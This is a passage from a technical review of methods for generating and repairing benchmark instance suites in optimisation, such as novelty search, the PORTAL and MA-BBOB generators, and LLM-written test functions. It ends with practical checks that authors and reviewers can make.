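Aiming at one point at a time is slow, since each search tends to converge on a single instance. *Novelty search* is an evolutionary method that rewards candidates for being unlike those it has already found. Marrero, Segredo and colleagues, in *A novelty-search approach to filling an instance-space with diverse and discriminatory instances*, used it to produce a varied set of knapsack instances in one run, all chosen to suit the same solver. The score of an instance is

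f = φp + (1 − φ)s.

The performance term p is the profit that the chosen solver earns minus the profit of its best rival. The novelty term s is the average distance, in feature space, to the three most similar instances seen so far. The score gives p a weight of φ and s a weight of 1 − φ. Suppose φ is 0.6, one instance has p = 20 and s = 5, and another has p = 10 and s = 25. Their scores are 14 and 16, so the second instance ranks higher despite its smaller win. This matters for a suite because a search for the largest win alone would miss the regions where a solver is only slightly better.

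An instance enters the final set only if it is more than a threshold distance from every instance already there. To measure coverage, the researchers divided a two-dimensional map into 625 cells and compared the number of instances in each with a perfectly even spread, which would score 1. A single run gave 33 to 38 instances on average and a score of about 0.4, while pooling ten runs gave more than 330 instances and scores of 0.65 to 0.68. Coverage scores from different methods are therefore comparable only if the methods had similar numbers of runs. Running longer did not replace repeating the search, since the instances that favoured different solvers overlapped more at 1,500 generations than at 1,000.

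Marrero, Segredo and colleagues (2022), in *Synthesising Diverse and Discriminatory Sets of Instances using Novelty Search*, compared novelty search with a search that rewarded only performance. Novelty search raised the coverage score from 0.60 to 0.79 for four versions of one evolutionary algorithm, and from 0.62 to 0.79 for four simple heuristics.

Marrero and colleagues then tried COMBO, MINKNAP and EXPKNAP on instances with 1,000 items. Most of the new instances lay in two corners of the map, far from both the old knapsack classes and the instances that Smith-Miles and colleagues had evolved. COMBO was fastest in part of this new area and MINKNAP in the rest. The two groups' maps use different features, so these results may not show that the earlier repair missed a large gap. Marrero and colleagues described instances mainly by simple summaries, such as the largest weight and the average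 ratio of profit to weight, and set every capacity at 80% of the total weight. Both solvers also finish in a few milliseconds, so the difference in speed may matter little to a user.

The bin packing results show that failing to find a kind of instance does not prove that none exist. Novelty search looked for instances on which one of four heuristics beat the other three. It found 1,476 for best fit, 855 for first fit, 11 for worst fit and none for next fit. Alissa and colleagues had already evolved 1,000 instances for each heuristic, including next fit. Those 4,000 instances crowd together on one side of the map and score 0.35 for coverage. The novelty set scores 0.56 but contains no instances on which next fit wins.

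Marrero and colleagues also describe a generator that Jooken and colleagues proposed in 2022. Most of its knapsack instances fall in the region of the map that Smith-Miles and colleagues had already filled, but they are much harder to solve than earlier ones, despite being smaller. A region can look full and still lack its hardest instances, which is another reason not to assume that a suite is complete because its map is evenly covered.

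### Choosing from a larger pool

If a suite is unbalanced because it contains too many similar instances, removing some takes less work than evolving new ones. One simple procedure goes through the pool and keeps an instance only if it is far enough from everything kept so far. Novelty search builds its final set this way, and the maximum flow networks were thinned by a similar rule.

Which instances are kept can depend on the order in which they are considered. Suppose five instances have the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 on a single feature, and kept instances must be more than 2.5 apart. Starting from 0 and going up, the procedure keeps 0, 3 and 10. Starting from 1, it keeps only 1 and 10. Anyone who selects instances this way should publish the order, or repeat the selection with several orders and check that the algorithms' ranking stays the same.

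A balanced subset is good for finding out what algorithms can do, but averages meant for a particular user still need weights that reflect that user's mix of instances.

Selecting instances by their features before seeing any results is safer than selecting them by results. Muñoz and Smith-Miles suggest discarding instances that are easy for all algorithms and generating harder ones. This saves computing time but favours instances that are hard for today's methods. Selection also cannot add a kind of instance that the pool lacks.

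### Generators with more control

Generators can supply as many instances as a researcher wants, but an ordinary one produces a limited range. PORTAL, the generator for continuous functions by Yazdani and colleagues, gives the user separate controls for the properties of a function. It works in three layers:

- A component is one basin, with settings for its curvature, elongation, rotation and ripples, which can differ by direction.
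- A landscape combines several basins by taking the lowest of their values at each point.
- A full problem adds up several landscapes, each with its own variables and weight.

When PORTAL takes the lowest value, basins that rise slowly can dominate the landscape. Suppose one basin rises as r², where r is the distance from its centre, and another rises as √r. At a distance of 100, their heights are 10,000 and 10, so the second basin determines the shape of almost the whole landscape. To correct this, PORTAL rescales the basins to rise by the same amount at a reference distance. If both rise by 100 at a distance of 100, they become r²/100 and 10√r, and both shape the landscape. Without this correction, most functions in a large random collection could have much the same shape despite their varied settings.

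Hooker wanted this kind of control for scientific experiments, because it lets a researcher increase the elongation step by step and see where an algorithm fails. It doesn't show which settings occur in practice. A suite drawn at random from PORTAL would represent the ranges its designers suggest for each setting.

MA-BBOB instead mixes existing BBOB functions in random proportions, which gives an unlimited supply of related functions for little effort. Yazdani and colleagues object that users cannot directly control properties such as elongation or ruggedness. Wang, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Instance Generation for Meta-Black-Box Optimization through Latent Space Reverse Engineering*, add that mixtures may stay within the range of the functions they combine.

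Their own method starts from 32,400 shifted and rotated versions of the BBOB functions. A neural network learns to compress each function's landscape features into two numbers and to reconstruct the features from them. The researchers placed a grid of 16 × 16 points on the resulting map and evolved a formula for each point, which gave 256 functions. They then trained four learned optimisers on each of four sets: the new functions, BBOB, MA-BBOB and functions evolved by the earlier method of Muñoz and Smith-Miles. They tested the optimisers on held-out functions from all four sets.

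| Training set | Mean score (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| 256 new functions | 0.798 |
| BBOB | 0.794 |
| MA-BBOB | 0.784 |
| Earlier evolved functions | 0.782 |

The new functions come first, but by only 0.004, with standard deviations of around 0.05. The other two supposedly broader sets did worse on average than plain BBOB. Wang and colleagues also report that the new functions were the best training set for three collections of realistic problems, but they summarise those results by rank, which doesn't show how large the differences are. So far, this is weak evidence that training on a wider suite produces more general optimisers. The new map also comes entirely from BBOB functions, so the method fills in their range more than it extends it.

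Language models can write test functions too. Ono, Harada and Miura (2026), in *An Evolutionary Framework for Automatic Optimization Benchmark Generation via Large Language Models*, gave a model one or two existing formulas and asked for a new five-variable formula on which one algorithm outperforms another. The algorithms were a genetic algorithm and differential evolution, which creates candidate solutions from the differences between existing ones. A program ran each algorithm 20 times on every formula, ranked all 40 results together, and kept the formulas on which the chosen algorithm ranked best. The ideal score is 0.256, which is the sum of ranks 1 to 20 (210) divided by the sum of ranks 1 to 40 (820).

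| Method | Ideal score when favouring the genetic algorithm | Ideal score when favouring differential evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with evolution | 8 of 10 searches | 9 of 10 |
| Language model without evolution | 3 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Conventional evolution of formulas | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Earlier generator with tuned parameters | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Differential evolution usually beats the genetic algorithm on problems like these, so functions that favour it are easy to find, and the right-hand column is weak evidence that the language model helps. The left-hand column is better evidence. Conventional evolution of formulas also often missed the requested number of variables. Its best formulas for the genetic algorithm used only 1.6 of the five variables on average, and three were constants.

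The score depends only on the order of the results, so it can reward negligible differences. On one of the functions that favoured the genetic algorithm, the two algorithms' best values agreed to three significant figures (0.270). Many of the language model's functions also lay close to three BBOB functions on a map of landscape features. The method separates two named algorithms well, which is useful for debugging, but it isn't yet a way to fill a suite's gaps.

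### Real instances, renewed and hidden

Real instances are the most direct remedy for a suite that does not resemble its target, but Kononova and colleagues explain that they are hard to turn into a suite because existing collections consist mostly of engineering design tasks, such as trusses, pressure vessels and power systems. Physics fixes the constants in these tasks, so it is hard to vary their difficulty or produce more of them.

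Some researchers model a generator on a real problem. Kononova and colleagues cite one that produces quickly evaluated formulas resembling several vehicle dynamics problems, and another, Ealain, that produces versions of a camera optimisation problem when the user changes the surroundings. Each stays close to a single application, so it is likely to help people working on that application most. Muñoz and Smith-Miles argue that real instances reflect past and current uses and do not prepare an algorithm for new ones. A suite with separately labelled real and synthetic parts would serve both current and new uses.

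Organisers can also renew a suite by drawing new instances before each comparison. With a random generator this takes very little effort, and it removes any advantage that came from luck on the old instances. However, redrawing does not expose methods fitted to the generator, such as the FunSearch packing rules or the special solvers for BPPLIB's AI and ANI classes. To detect this specialisation, the organisers would have to hold back a whole generator or data source.

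Hiding instances is harder in optimisation than in machine learning. A Kaggle contest can publish its test photographs and hide the labels, but a solver has to read the whole instance. The organisers of an optimisation contest would therefore have to run the entrants' code themselves, on the same hardware, and give little feedback until the end. The hidden set must also be large and varied, as the few Kaggle contests with unreliable scores showed.

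### What a repair costs

Any repaired suite can become the new standard, as Pisinger's knapsack classes did, and developers can then tune their optimisers to it. If they train optimisers on the functions of Wang and colleagues, the functions can no longer serve as a neutral test of those optimisers.

New instances also make it harder to compare results over time. If an old solver solved 90% of the old suite and a new solver solves 70% of the new one, we can't tell from those figures which is better. Rerunning the old solver, as Delorme, Iori and Martello did for bin packing, resolves this if its code still works. Keeping the old suite unchanged and publishing results on both suites allows comparison with papers whose code has been lost.

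Rebuilt maps have the same problem, because their axes change. Smith-Miles and colleagues placed their evolved instances on the first knapsack map, which shows what the repair added, and then built a second map, which shows whether the conclusions depend on the old axes.

### Checks that authors and reviewers can make now

None of these checks requires a new suite:

- Report results for each class of instances as well as the average. On the knapsack map, one class out of 20 accounted for most of MINKNAP's mean time.
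- Include a strong general method that predates the new ones. Best fit did this job for the language-model packing rules, and the winner of the 2005 CEC competition did it for later journal methods.
- Tune all the competitors on the same instances with the same effort. In the experiment by Fregonara and colleagues, tuning only one model on the test set often put it ahead of a rival.
- Draw new instances from the same generator, or move the optimum of a continuous function, and run everything again. A method that always moves towards the centre of the search box will fail this test.
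- Test on a source that played no part in development. The FunSearch rule FSW easily beat best fit on its own kind of instance and came last on every other dataset.
- Give the size of each difference as well as the winner. The timetabling map showed clear regions for two algorithms whose average results were almost the same.
- If a program evolved the test instances, name the algorithms that guided it and add one that did not. The functions that Ono and colleagues evolved separate one version of a genetic algorithm from one version of differential evolution, and they may not separate other algorithms.
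- Before calling an empty region impossible, try a second way of filling it. Novelty search found no bin packing instance that suits next fit, although another method had already produced 1,000.
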